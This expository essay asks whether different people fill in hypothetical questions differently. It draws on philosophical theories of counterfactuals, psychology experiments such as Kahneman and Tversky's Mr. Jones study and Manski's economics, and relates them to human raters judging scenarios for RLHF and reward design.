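# Whether different people imagine the same hypothetical differently, and what follows for teaching machines human preferences

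## What a hypothetical question leaves to the person who answers it

A hypothetical question asks someone to suppose a situation and say what would happen, what they would do, or whether they would like it. Doctors ask such questions about treatments a patient has not yet had, and economists ask them in surveys about goods that no shop sells. The question states one or a few changes to the world, and the person who answers supplies the rest. Two people can supply different details and so answer different questions, often without noticing.

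### The terms

A hypothetical is any supposed situation that someone offers for judgement, whether or not it contradicts known facts. "If it rains on Saturday, will you still come?" is a hypothetical even though it may well rain. A counterfactual is a claim or thought about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If it had rained last Saturday, we would have stayed at home", said after a dry weekend. The antecedent is the "if" part, here "it had rained last Saturday". The scenario is the whole situation a person imagines on hearing the antecedent, including everything the words did not state, such as how hard it rained, whether the hosts had put up a tent, and whether the buses were running.

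The meaning of "counterfactual" varies a little between fields. Philosophers usually apply the word to a form of sentence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that such a sentence need not be contrary to fact. For example, someone can say "If Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he now shows" as evidence that Jones did swallow arsenic. In psychology, Byrne's *Counterfactual Thought* (2016) defines a counterfactual more narrowly, as an imagined alternative to past reality, and uses "prefactual" for imagined alternatives about the future.

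The antecedent of a hypothetical, its "if" clause, leaves much unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of an ordinary match, but only given oxygen in the room, a dry match head, little wind and enough friction, and the list has no obvious end. People fill in the background about matches so similarly that nobody remarks on it, but a question about a person's life gives them more room to differ. Nobody fills in everything, either. Byrne notes that working memory is limited and that people build sparse mental models of the possibilities they consider. Two people can therefore also differ because one of them never thought of something that decided the other's answer.

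### Four points at which two people can part

Suppose Ines and Tomas work at a firm that recently gave a post in its Oslo office to somebody else, and a researcher asks them, "If you had been offered the job abroad, would you have wanted to take it?"

Ines and Tomas may first read the if-clause differently. "Offered the job abroad" could mean a permanent contract or a two-year secondment. The offer could be a formal one with a salary, or a manager's remark that the post was theirs if they wanted it. Ines may imagine an offer made last month, while Tomas imagines one made five years ago, when the firm opened the office and he was single.

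They may also hold different facts fixed. Ines's father was ill this spring. She may imagine him still ill, since an offer from Oslo would not have cured him, or she may set the illness aside because she takes the question to be about the job. Tomas, who speaks no Norwegian, can imagine getting the offer anyway, or earning it by learning the language first. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a forum post on a related problem for machines, has a stranger example. A reasoner who supposes that a man took no part in a brawl, but keeps the fact of his tattoo, may have to invent a "mad tattooist" who works on people in their sleep. Philosophers have tried to use similarity between possible worlds to determine which facts should stay fixed, and psychologists have studied which facts people most readily change, a property they call mutability.

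Even if Ines and Tomas agree on the offer and the background, they may expect different things to follow. For example, they may differ on whether a partner would have found work in Oslo, or whether the head office would have taken them back afterwards. The hypothetical doesn't specify either, yet a reply of yes or no depends on both.

After imagining the outcome, people must still decide how they value it. Suppose Ines and Tomas imagine the same three years: the family together, a third more pay, long winters, and two visits a year to ageing parents. Ines may want that life and Tomas may not.

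Only this last disagreement is a value difference, meaning one that remains when two people imagine the same situation. If they read the antecedent differently, hold different facts fixed or expect different consequences, they are imagining different situations, and the resulting disagreement is a scenario difference. Both kinds of difference can occur together.

Expected feelings are hard to classify as part of the scenario or as a value. Tomas may say that he would have been lonely in Oslo. That is a prediction, and a friend who knows him well could tell him it is wrong. It therefore seems best to count expected feelings as part of the scenario and to keep "value" for the weight he gives to loneliness against pay. People do not usually separate the two when they answer, so a researcher who wants to distinguish them has to ask about each one separately.

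### One answer from two scenarios, two answers from one set of values

Suppose Ines and Tomas care about the same things to the same degree. Both value life with their families well above salary and dislike financial risk. Ines assumes that her husband could not have left his job, so she pictures herself alone in Oslo and answers no. Tomas assumes that his family would have come with him and answers yes. A researcher who records only the answers will conclude that Tomas is more adventurous or more ambitious than Ines, even though they would have agreed if they had imagined the same scenario.

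If Tomas still pictured his family in Oslo but had heard that the office was losing money and expected it to close within a year, he would now answer no as well. The two colleagues would then give the same answer but respond differently to a better offer. Only Ines would change her mind if the firm promised to find work for partners, and only Tomas would if it guaranteed him his old post on return.

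Economists have met this problem in their own data. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the other player accepts, both keep their shares, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as a sign that people prefer fairness. Manski imagines two kinds of proposer. Some want only to maximise their own payoff. Others care equally about both players, which he represents by having them maximise the product of the two payoffs. He then gives each kind of proposer one of three expectations about how likely an offer is to be accepted. With $100 to divide, the best offers are as follows.

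| What the proposer expects | Cares only about own payoff | Cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Chance of acceptance rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Chance of acceptance rises from 0% at $0 to 100% only at $100 | $50 | $67 |

In the top row, a selfish proposer who offers c dollars keeps 100 − c if the other player accepts, which he expects to happen with probability 1/2 + c/100. His expected takings are the product of those two numbers. They peak at c = 25, where a 75% chance of keeping $75 is worth $56.25 on average. He would expect an even split to be accepted for certain, but it would bring him only $50. In the middle row, the expected chance of acceptance is c/(100 − c), so his expected takings are c and grow with every dollar he offers until he reaches half.

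Four of the six types offer an even split, and in the middle row the selfish and the fair-minded make the same offer. In the "own payoff" column, people with identical values make different offers. The types are invented, so the example cannot be used to estimate how many real proposers are selfish, but it does show that no one could work this out from the offers alone. Manski reports a parallel result about education. If young people ignore their own ability when they guess what further schooling would earn them, an economist who assumes that they consider it may mistake a difference in expectations for a difference in values, and wrongly conclude from their choices that earnings do not matter to them.

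In the ultimatum game, the players at least face a real choice. A survey question about an imagined choice adds to the difficulty, because respondents know less than they would if the choice were real. Manski (1999) concludes in *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios* that such questions elicit preferences mixed with expectations of future events. He assumes ideal respondents, who answer honestly and coherently and understand that their behaviour would depend on things they have not yet learned, so more careful or candid respondents would not remove the mixture.

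### Telling a machine what people want

Engineers who want a machine to act on people's preferences face the same difficulty. Many systems learn by trial and error from a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or step to represent what a person wants the machine to achieve. A cleaning robot might gain ten points for a clean floor and lose fifty for a broken vase, and training adjusts its behaviour to earn a high total. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a task like giving helpful answers, so chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. People rate the model's replies or choose the better of two, a second program learns to score replies by predicting those judgements, and further training makes the model more likely to give replies that score well.

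Whether an engineer specifies a machine's goals or raters supply their preferences, someone has to judge situations that have not occurred. An engineer who sets a fifty-point penalty for breaking a vase has in effect answered a hypothetical question about a robot that can finish the floor only by knocking something over, and she had a particular vase in mind. Raters who compare two replies to a question about chest pain never meet the patient. One may picture an anxious student and prefer the reply that calms, while another may picture a seventy-year-old man and prefer the reply that sends him to hospital. Disagreement between raters is hard to interpret because the record includes their choices but not the patients they imagined. Waiting for real experience would not help much, since the machine should never cause some of the outcomes, and a widely used system will meet far more situations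 than its designers could experience first.

### What would show that the scenario differs

Researchers cannot tell from the answer alone whether two people imagined different scenarios or have different values, so they need other evidence. Manski recommends that economists ask people directly for their expectations, as probabilities, and combine these with data on their choices. In the Oslo case, a researcher could ask how likely it is, out of a hundred, that a partner would have come along. If people who answered yes give much higher figures than people who answered no, that is a first sign that the two groups imagined different situations.

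It is only a first sign, because people may form the picture to fit an attitude they already hold. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) describes studies that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1948. Students who heard that their peers thought badly of "politicians" took the word to mean corrupt or low-status officeholders, while students who heard that their peers thought well of politicians thought of statesmen such as Franklin D. Roosevelt. Someone who has already said no to Oslo could likewise describe a bleak Oslo to fit that answer.

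A better test gives people a scenario and observes whether their answers change. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) examines the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own choices. In one study, people who made different choices had also interpreted the options differently, in ways that matched their choices. In another, the experimenters led people to interpret the options in the same way, and those people tended to make the same choice. The second finding is stronger evidence here because the experimenters prompted the interpretation, so people could not have adopted it to justify a choice they had already made. The false consensus effect was also larger for general questions than for specific ones, as one would expect if people overlook how much of the question they filled in themselves.

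Researchers can safely attribute disagreement about a hypothetical scenario to different values only if they have fixed the scenario for everyone who answers. Hypothetical choices in market research typically cannot specify everything a respondent needs, according to *Statistical Analysis of Choice Experiments and Surveys* (2005), and respondents may fill the gaps in ways that the design of the question cannot control. *Scenario adjustment in stated preference research* describes how respondents may also override what the question does specify, by assuming that things would turn out differently in their own case.

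The opposite mistake is to assume that people nearly always imagine a scenario differently. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) examines the old idea that opponents may be responding to a "different object of judgment". It found many such differences between political camps, but people overestimated them far more often than they underestimated them. In one comparison, 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students rated how typical various abortions were, from a pregnancy after rape to one after a casual affair. The two groups differed by 0.9 points on a combined index, too small a gap to distinguish from chance. The pro-choice students had guessed a gap of 4.0 points, and the pro-life students had guessed 2.4.

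Byrne also describes broader evidence of agreement, and calls it a striking discovery that most people imagine the same sorts of alternatives when they think about how an event might have gone differently. But most of that research concerns "if only" thoughts, in which people know how things turned out and pick the fact they would change. In the Oslo question, the questioner picks the change and the respondent has to imagine the consequences. When Byrne reviewed the research in 2016, psychologists had done comparatively little work on "what if" thoughts of this kind, and whether they are like "if only" thoughts was on her list of open questions.

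## Why the words of a counterfactual do not settle what to imagine

Ines and Tomas might have imagined Oslo differently even if the researcher had worded the question better or they had thought harder about what it meant. Since the 1940s, philosophers have worked on the closely related problem of what makes a counterfactual true. They found that it depends on which facts a person carries over into the supposed situation, and the sentence itself does not list those facts.

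### Which truths to keep

Nelson Goodman posed the problem in a 1947 essay, using the example of a match that would have lit if someone had struck it. To infer that the match would have lit, a speaker needs the laws of nature and some true statements about the background, such as that the match was dry and there was oxygen in the room. Goodman asked which true statements the speaker may use. The speaker cannot use all of them, because one is that nobody struck the match.

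Suppose a match was dry and was never struck or lit. To imagine striking it, a speaker has to drop the fact that it wasn't struck, but that doesn't settle which other facts to keep. If the speaker keeps the dryness and the oxygen, the laws of nature imply that the match would have lit. If the speaker instead keeps the oxygen and the fact that the match did not light, the same laws imply that it would not have been dry. "If I had struck this match, it would have been wet" is absurd, but the reasoning behind it is as valid as the reasoning that the match would have lit, and differs only in which fact the speaker gives up.

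Goodman considered letting the speaker keep only those truths that would still have been true if he had struck the match. This restriction keeps the fact that the match was dry and excludes the fact that it did not light. But the restriction is itself a counterfactual, so it relies on the kind of judgement that Goodman wanted to explain, and he found no way to avoid this circularity.

### Caesar and the two composers

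People agree about matches even without a rule, but W. V. Quine looked for cases where they might not. *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* (Rieger, 2017) quotes a pair of examples that Quine adapted from Goodman. In both, Julius Caesar commands a modern war, which philosophers usually take to be the Korean War. One speaker says he would use the atom bomb, and another says he would use catapults. Both speakers keep something true of the real Caesar. The first keeps his ruthlessness but gives him the weapons of 1950, while the second also keeps his knowledge of weapons. Quine thought a listener could only guess which facts to keep, based on a sympathetic sense of the speaker's purpose. He expected to hear the atom-bomb version more often, because more speakers would have a use for its lesson.

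The other pair concerns the composers Georges Bizet, who was French, and Giuseppe Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Either change makes the antecedent true and leaves the other man's nationality alone. It is hard even to guess at a purpose here. Quine wondered whether any coherent theory could decide between such examples, and concluded that counterfactuals had no place in the strict language of science.

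To call a glass fragile is to say that it would break if someone struck it. Quine did accept words like "fragile", because he took fragility to be a physical state of the glass. People who share a rough theory of how glass is built also share an idea of what stays the same when they imagine someone striking it.

### Choosing the world in which to check the claim

Stalnaker (1968) asked how a claim about an unrealised possibility can be open to evidence at all, when investigators can gather evidence only in the actual world. His theory uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. As *On Stalnaker's Indicative Conditionals* explains, it is often set out with a selection function, which takes a proposition and a starting world and returns the closest world in which that proposition is true. Writing A for the antecedent, C for the consequent and f for the function:

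"If A, then C" is true at world w if and only if C is true at the world f(A, w).

*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) restates a similar theory from 1973. It holds that "if A were true, C would be true" is true when some world where both A and C are true is more like the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. Lewis allows several worlds to tie for closest, whereas Stalnaker's function must return exactly one.

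Verdi and Bizet could have been compatriots in several ways. Verdi could have been French, with Bizet unchanged, or Bizet could have been Italian, with Verdi unchanged. Worlds in which both men are Spanish are further from the actual world, since they change two nationalities instead of one. Suppose that the French world and the Italian world are equally close to the actual one.

For Lewis, "Bizet would have been Italian" is true only if the world where both are Italian is closer than every world where the two are compatriots and Bizet is not Italian. The world where both are French is just as close, so the claim is false, and "Verdi would have been French" is false for the same reason. Stalnaker's selection function must pick one of the two worlds, which makes one claim true and the other false. But the way people use the sentence doesn't determine which world it picks, so Stalnaker treats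 both claims as indeterminate. He still counts a longer sentence as true if it is true whichever world is picked.

| Claim about the composers, had they been compatriots | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| Bizet would have been Italian | False | Indeterminate |
| Verdi would have been French | False | Indeterminate |
| Both would have been French or both would have been Italian | True | True |
| Either it is true that Bizet would have been Italian, or it is true that he would not have been | False | True |

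Neither theory settles whether to imagine both composers as French or both as Italian without more information about what counts as close. Rieger notes in a footnote that Verdi's birthplace near Parma belonged to Napoleon's empire in 1813, so a French Verdi may be a smaller departure from history than an Italian Bizet. A reader who doesn't know this will consider the two possibilities equally close, but one who does has a reason to imagine both men as French.

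### What counts towards similarity

The philosopher Kit Fine objected to Lewis's theory with a case about President Nixon. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses it and some small fault stops the missiles looks far more like the actual world than a world in ruins does, so Lewis's theory seems to make the claim false.

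Lewis replied that the similarity that matters is not the kind people have in mind when they call two worlds very different. He assumed a button that works perfectly and deterministic laws of nature, so two worlds that obey those laws and match exactly at one time match exactly at all times. He then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

| What happens | Violations of the actual laws | Exact match with actual history |
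|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, the missiles launch | One small one | Until just before the press |
| Nixon presses the button and events obey every law throughout | None | At no time, even in the remote past |
| Nixon presses the button, then the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | Two small ones | Until just before the press |
| Nixon presses the button, then the signal, his fingerprints, his memory and every other trace vanish | A great many, of different kinds | Until just before the press, and again soon afterwards |

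The ordinary judgement about Nixon is correct only if the world in the top row is the closest. Lewis found an order of priorities that makes it so:

1. Avoid large violations of law that involve many kinds of process in many places.
2. Make the region of exact match with actual history as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance, even in matters people care about greatly.

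The cover-up world fails on the first priority. The lawful world fails on the second, because it never matches actual history. The world with the vanishing signal matches history for as long as the top-row world does, but it needs two small violations instead of one, so it loses on the third. Its peaceful aftermath doesn't make up for this, because that is only an approximate resemblance.

Lewis openly worked backwards from counterfactuals he took to be true to the ranking that would make them true. Rieger complains that the ranking therefore has no independent support. The ranking can describe the agreement people already have, but it can't be derived this way when they disagree about what to imagine, because there are then no settled judgements to start from.

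Lewis's ranking would still settle part of the Oslo disagreement. If the question is about an offer made last month, Ines's father fell ill before the offer, so he must also be ill in the imagined case if its earlier history is to match the actual one exactly. Someone who sets his illness aside departs from Lewis's standard. But the ranking would not determine how the offer came about. Lewis allowed for a short transition between actual history and the supposed event, and noted that this transition might happen in various ways. The manager might have changed her mind, or the successful candidate might have withdrawn after hearing that the office was in trouble. Ines would have good reason to treat those as two different offers.

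The ranking also gives an odd result for the composers. Bizet was born in 1838, twenty-five years after Verdi. If the change has to happen at a birth, changing Bizet's leaves more of history intact, so the two men would both be Italian, which conflicts with Rieger's reason for making them French. If either could have changed citizenship as an adult, the two outcomes are tied again.

### Lewis's concession about context

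Lewis offered the ranking only for what he called the standard way of resolving the vagueness of counterfactuals, and he accepted that some contexts call for another. He borrowed an example about two men, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Reaching this second conclusion requires backtracking, which means revising the causes of a supposed event as well as its effects. Lewis thought that listeners rightly accept backtracking while someone is arguing for it, then return to their usual way of reasoning. Similarly, he thought it right to say either that Caesar would have used the bomb or that he would have used catapults, but not both together.

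Lewis went further in a passage of his 1973 book that Rieger quotes. He wrote that overall similarity depends on how much importance people attach to each of many respects of comparison, as when someone says that Seattle resembles San Francisco more than it resembles Los Angeles. He allowed that these weights may differ between people and between occasions, and may be indeterminate even for one person on one occasion.

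### The argument, step by step

Together, these points make an argument about disagreement:

1. Whether a counterfactual is true depends on a standard of similarity between worlds.
2. The words of the counterfactual do not determine that standard.
3. Speakers and listeners supply it from the context and their background beliefs.
4. Contexts and background beliefs differ between people.
5. So two people can hear the same words and evaluate different claims.

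Not every philosopher accepts that truth depends on similarity. Dorothy Edgington, whose work Rieger discusses, holds that counterfactuals with false antecedents have no truth values, though some are more reasonable than others. The argument still works if we replace "true" with "reasonable to accept", and Rieger points out that the question of what to keep fixed and what to vary arises for any theory of counterfactuals. John Hawthorne holds the more radical view that there is always exactly one closest world, whether or not anybody can tell which. Rieger finds this incredible. His paper opens with an old joke in which a boy learns that a girl has no sister, then asks whether her sister would like potato pancakes if she had one. There seems to be no fact for him to ask about. Even if Hawthorne is right, two people could still picture different worlds. At least one of them would have the wrong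 world, but they would still be disagreeing about the situation and not about its value.

The example of the composers is the best evidence that words do not determine the standard. J. L. Mackie gave a more everyday case, which Rieger also reports. Someone looks at a wet match and says, "If you had struck that match it would not have lit." This is true if we imagine the person striking the match while it is wet, but false if we imagine an observant person who would have dried it first. Stalnaker replied that context settles which proposition the sentence expresses, and that the proposition can then be true or false. This may explain how counterfactuals can be true, but it still means that the words alone do not settle what to imagine.

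According to Rieger, Lewis thought that many counterfactuals have the same truth value on every reasonable way of weighing similarities, and that some others are too vague for serious use. For nearly all purposes, "If I had let go of this plate, it would have fallen" is one of the first kind. So the second premise matters only when a reasonable change in how similarities are weighed changes the answer. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many counterfactuals are like that.

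More detailed wording helps, but nobody can write down every assumption in advance, because most only become visible when somebody proposes an exception. For example, "If Hannah had drunk coffee, she would have been happy" sounds fine until someone adds that the coffee had petrol in it. The addition reverses the conclusion, so the listener must have been assuming ordinary coffee.

A detective story in Rieger, simplified from an example of Allan Gibbard's, shows that what people imagine when they consider a counterfactual depends partly on their background beliefs. Exactly one of the butler, the gardener and the cook committed a crime, and it was the butler. Holmes could see the gardener at the time, and Watson could see the cook. After the case is closed, Holmes can reasonably say that if it hadn't been the butler, it would have been the cook. Watson can reasonably say that it would have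 been the gardener. Neither has made a mistake about his evidence.

Rieger thinks that such sentences have two readings, which complicates the example. Holmes may be reporting what his evidence left open, or he may be making a claim about how events would have gone. On the second reading, the evidence about who was in view matters less than who else wanted the victim dead. If the gardener had drawn straws with the butler over who should do it, the gardener is the better answer. So Holmes and Watson could differ over the reading as well as the evidence.

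The argument leaves out differences in belief. People who agree on a standard of similarity can still imagine different scenarios, because the standard specifies which facts to carry over, and people can only carry over the facts they believe. Ines and Tomas could both apply Lewis's ranking faithfully and still disagree about whether a partner would have found work in Oslo, because they believe different things about the Norwegian labour market.

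Philosophers' examples can show only that standards might differ between people, and finding out whether they do takes empirical work. The most suggestive example is a puzzle from Sidney Morgenbesser. A friend offers you good odds on a coin landing heads, and you refuse. The coin, whose result nothing determines in advance, lands heads. The puzzle is whether you would have won if you had bet. Many people say yes, because the bet could not have affected the toss. Ian Phillips says no, because a chancy toss might have gone the other way. Both sides know all the facts of the case, so they seem to differ in what they hold fixed. Rieger doubts that anything could settle the matter. Lewis admitted that cases of this sort suggest different answers and that he would like to know why. But this is a dispute among a few philosophers with theories to defend, and it would be rash to generalise from them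 to the public.

### Whether there is a correct standard to find

If one standard were correct, people who used another would be making an error, and better reasoning might lead them to agree. Chris Leong, who has written a series of online posts on counterfactuals, doubts that any such standard exists independently of human thinking. He starts by noting how much depends on supposition, as when physicists imagine frictionless balls or mathematicians divide problems into cases that cannot all be true. He then argues that any attempt to explain or justify counterfactuals has to use them. For example, judging whether a way of imagining alternatives works well means comparing how things go with how they would have gone otherwise. Leong concludes that counterfactuals make sense only from within the practice of using them. He thinks evolution gave people this practice and that they then refine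 it with logic. On this view, reality contains no counterfactuals until people add them, and several ways of refining the practice may be equally good.

One reader objected that Leong had lumped together uses of counterfactuals with little in common: asking what would have happened if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, assuming a claim in order to refute it, and wondering what will follow if one doesn't post a comment. This reader suggested that the Kennedy question is like the word "chair". Its boundaries are blurred and no single definition is best, but English speakers share enough of its meaning to get by. Leong accepted nearly all of this, but thought that the different uses probably grew from the same intuitions. Another commenter held that testing theories takes agency as more basic than physics, because a theory is testable only if someone is able to make the observation that would refute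 it. Leong answered that testing requires counterfactuals and not agency, because it needs only a claim about what a result would show, whether or not anyone was free to run the experiment. The commenter thought the two ways of putting it were much the same. Steven Byrnes doubted that any notion of counterfactuals is fundamentally better than the one people already use, and he and Leong also argued over this in connection with a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

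Goodman found a circular definition, since he could not define which truths to keep without using counterfactuals. Leong's claim of circularity is broader, because he thinks the whole practice of using counterfactuals has no justification outside itself. If he is right, nothing outside the practice can settle whether Ines or Tomas is right. But that would not mean they imagine different things. Evolution might have given everybody much the same habits, and a human construction can be very uniform.

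### When conversation fixes the standard

The most serious objection to the argument is that shared convention and the context of a conversation may nearly always fix the standard, in which case the differences between people will seldom matter. The comparison with "chair" supports this objection, since someone who asks for a chair from the next room usually gets one even though the word has blurred boundaries. Similarly, someone who says "If it hadn't started to rain, I would have been on time" conveys that the rain caused the delay, and nobody asks what the weather would have been instead.

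This seems right about most ordinary talk. A conversation about what French opera lacked would break the tie between the composers, since everyone would picture a French Verdi. The listener knows the purpose, which Quine thought essential, and can ask if in doubt. Lewis added that listeners charitably tend to choose a standard on which the speaker could be right. Rieger warns that widespread agreement about counterfactuals might only reflect shared confusion or prejudice. That's a fair worry about whether the counterfactuals are true, but people who share a prejudice still imagine the same thing.

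Even in ordinary talk, a conversation can go well when people imagine different scenarios. Leong's reader gave the example of someone saying that American national income would be a bit higher if Oswald had not shot Kennedy. One listener might take this as praise for Kennedy's economic policies, and another as a claim that the news of his death discouraged people. Both could agree with the speaker while imagining different histories.

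The objection is much weaker when a stranger puts a novel case in writing. If Ines's sister asks about Oslo over dinner, both of them know about their father, and Ines can tell whether her sister is asking about the job or about whether Ines is happy. A respondent filling in the researcher's form usually can't ask what the question means, so she has to guess its purpose, and different respondents may guess differently. Lewis's charitable listener does not help much either, because he adjusts his standard to make sense of what somebody has asserted. The form contains no assertion about what Ines would have wanted, so the respondent has no claim to interpret charitably.

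The problem is worse when the subject is unfamiliar. People have talked about matches and lateness all their lives and have had many chances to correct misunderstandings, but they have had few chances to do so with a medical treatment that does not exist yet. Still, strangers share a language and much general knowledge, and they may imagine things more similarly than the philosophers' examples suggest. Psychologists have tested part of this by recording which facts people change when they imagine an alternative.

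## Which facts people change when they imagine an alternative

Psychologists usually study which facts people change by telling them a story that ends badly and asking them to complete the sentence "If only...". The answers tend to follow the same few patterns, which are the strongest evidence that people imagine alternatives in similar ways. But in the best-known experiment, two students picked at random would more often than not have changed different facts.

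### The simulation heuristic

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people often answer questions about events by simulating them mentally. A person starts from a mental model of the situation, changes a starting condition if the question calls for it, and notices how easily the model produces a given outcome. If the outcome comes easily, she judges that it was likely or that it nearly happened. For example, to decide whether a remark about someone's mother caused a couple's quarrel, she can remove the remark from her model and see whether they still quarrel. This mental shortcut can mislead, because an outcome with one plausible story behind it will seem more likely than one that could come about in many ways, each unlikely.

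Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the idea with two travellers, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees, who share a car to the airport and get stuck in traffic. They arrive half an hour after both flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. Asked which man would be more upset, 96% of a sample of students chose Mr. Tees. Both men had expected to miss their flights, so Mr. Tees had no more reason than Mr. Crane to be disappointed. Kahneman and Tversky argued that he would be more upset because he could imagine arriving five minutes earlier more easily than Mr. Crane could imagine arriving thirty minutes earlier.

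This is odd, because someone who can imagine a unicorn should have no trouble imagining a clear road to the airport. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that something constrains the alternatives people consider, and ran an experiment to find out what.

### Mr. Jones's drive home

Students at the University of British Columbia read about Mr. Jones, a 47-year-old banking executive with three children and a sick wife. Sixty-two students read a "route" version, in which he left the office at his regular time but drove home along the shore to enjoy the view, because the day was exceptionally clear. Another 61 read a "time" version, in which he left early to do chores for his wife and took his regular route.

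The rest of the story was the same. A traffic light turned amber as Mr. Jones approached, and he braked hard although he could easily have driven through. His family knew he often did this. When the light changed he started to cross, and a truck driven by a teenage boy on drugs hit his car and killed him. The students then read that his family and their friends often thought "If only..." in the days that followed, and wrote down how that thought might have continued.

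| What the first answer changed | Unusual route, usual time | Usual route, unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 (51%) | 8 (13%) |
| The time he left the office | 2 (3%) | 16 (26%) |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 (22%) | 19 (31%) |
| The truck driver | 13 (20%) | 18 (29%) |
| Something else | 3 (5%) | 1 (2%) |

The percentages are approximate because they are based on the column totals, which are slightly higher than the stated numbers of students. The story still clearly affected what students changed. They changed the route about four times as often when it was unusual, and the time about eight times as often when that was unusual. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to cross-country skiing. People readily make "downhill" changes, which replace something surprising with something normal, but much less often make "uphill" changes, which introduce something unlikely.

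They also described horizontal changes, which replace one arbitrary value with another that is just as likely. For example, Mr. Jones would have driven through the junction safely if he had reached it two or three seconds earlier, but no student mentioned this. The students agreed more about which facts to keep than about which to change.

The low figures for the truck driver are also surprising, because he seems the obvious cause of the accident. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people change something about whoever they are attending to, and called this the focus rule. To test it, they wrote a version of the story that named the boy driving the truck Tom and explained that he had grabbed the car keys from a table during a quarrel with his father. Of the students who answered for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, most often by keeping the keys off the table. Only 28% of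 those who answered for Mr. Jones's relatives mentioned Tom at all. Both groups had read the same story, so the difference came from the role they had taken.

### Norm theory and what counts as normal

In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) tried to explain why some alternatives come to mind easily. They proposed that after an event happens, it brings to mind its own set of comparisons. Some are memories of similar events, and others are alternatives that the person invents on the spot. The comparisons all share certain features of the event, which they called immutable, but can differ in its other features, which are mutable. An event seems abnormal if alternatives to it come to mind easily.

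The theory gives each feature a normality score between 0 and 1:

normality of a feature = how available it is ÷ how available the most available alternative is

Suppose thinking about Mr. Jones's drive brings his ordinary road to mind five times as strongly as the shore road. The ordinary road then scores 1 and the shore road scores 0.2, so the shore road stands out as the fact to change.

Because people work out these comparisons afterwards, something can seem normal even if nobody expected it. Kahneman and Miller describe an observer in a restaurant who sees a guest wince at the first taste of the soup. If a second guest then stifles a cry on tasting soup from the same tureen, the observer isn't surprised, even if he didn't predict it, because the second reaction reminds him of the first and he interprets the two together.

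The theory also gives a reason to expect disagreement, because people draw their comparisons from their own memories, and what is normal for one person may not be for another. Even a single story can have more than one standard of what is normal. Braking hard at an amber light was normal for Mr. Jones, but a reader might think it unusual among drivers in general. Letting him drive through is an uphill change by his own standard and a downhill one by the standard of other drivers. That change was the most common one in the time version, so the preference for restoring what is normal does not predict the answers unless we know which standard each student used.

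Kahneman and Miller used another story in which the two standards conflict. One man almost never picks up hitchhikers and another frequently does. Each gives a hitchhiker a lift and is robbed by him. Of 138 people, 88% thought the man who had broken his habit would feel more regret. But 77% thought other people would criticise the man who frequently picked up hitchhikers more severely, presumably because most people consider his habit unwise.

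Kutscher and Feldman (2019), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated this study and two others with 684 Americans recruited online, and published their plans in advance. They replicated the hitchhiker result and a result about two men who have similar car accidents, one on his regular route and the other on a route he takes only for a change of scenery. In the original car accident study, 82% of 92 people expected the second man to be more upset.

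The third result did not replicate. In an earlier experiment, people awarded more compensation to a man shot during a robbery if he was in a shop he rarely visited than if he was in his regular one. Kutscher and Feldman found no significant difference in compensation, though people still considered the robbery more regrettable in the rarely visited shop. The effect on judgements of regret seems reliable, but it may not extend to decisions about what a victim deserves. In these replications, people rated or compared outcomes. They did not repeat the task in which students chose what to change about Mr. Jones's day, so the replications support the explanation for that task's results more than the exact percentages.

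### Control, action and order

Later research found several other patterns, which Byrne's 2016 review calls "fault lines" in people's picture of an event. The review gives the direction of each pattern and the conditions under which it disappears, but not the share of people who followed it.

People tend to change events that someone could control. In one story, Steven gets home too late to save his dying wife because he stopped for a beer and got stuck in traffic. Readers more often imagine him skipping the beer than avoiding the traffic. People who have lost a child or spouse in a car accident also tend to think about what they themselves could have done, such as not letting the person go to the shop, even when another driver was to blame. But if Steven was late because he visited his elderly parents, readers tend not to change the visit, although he could have skipped it. They seem to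 treat a moral duty as fixed. This suggests that two people who disagree about what a son owes his parents might change different facts, so their different values would lead them to imagine different scenarios.

The preference for controllable events also depends on whether people read about a situation or experience it. In one task, a player chooses between two sealed envelopes, one containing an easy multiplication problem such as 7 × 3 and the other a hard one such as 67 × 83. To win a prize, the player must solve the chosen problem mentally in thirty seconds. Readers who hear that a player picked the hard problem and failed tend to think "if only she had chosen the other envelope". Players who fail the task themselves tend to wish they had had more time, or a pen and paper. Observers who watch the game answer like the players, so the difference isn't just that people make excuses for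 themselves. Many of the experiments on these patterns used written stories, so some of the agreement they found may come from people reading about the situation rather than experiencing it.

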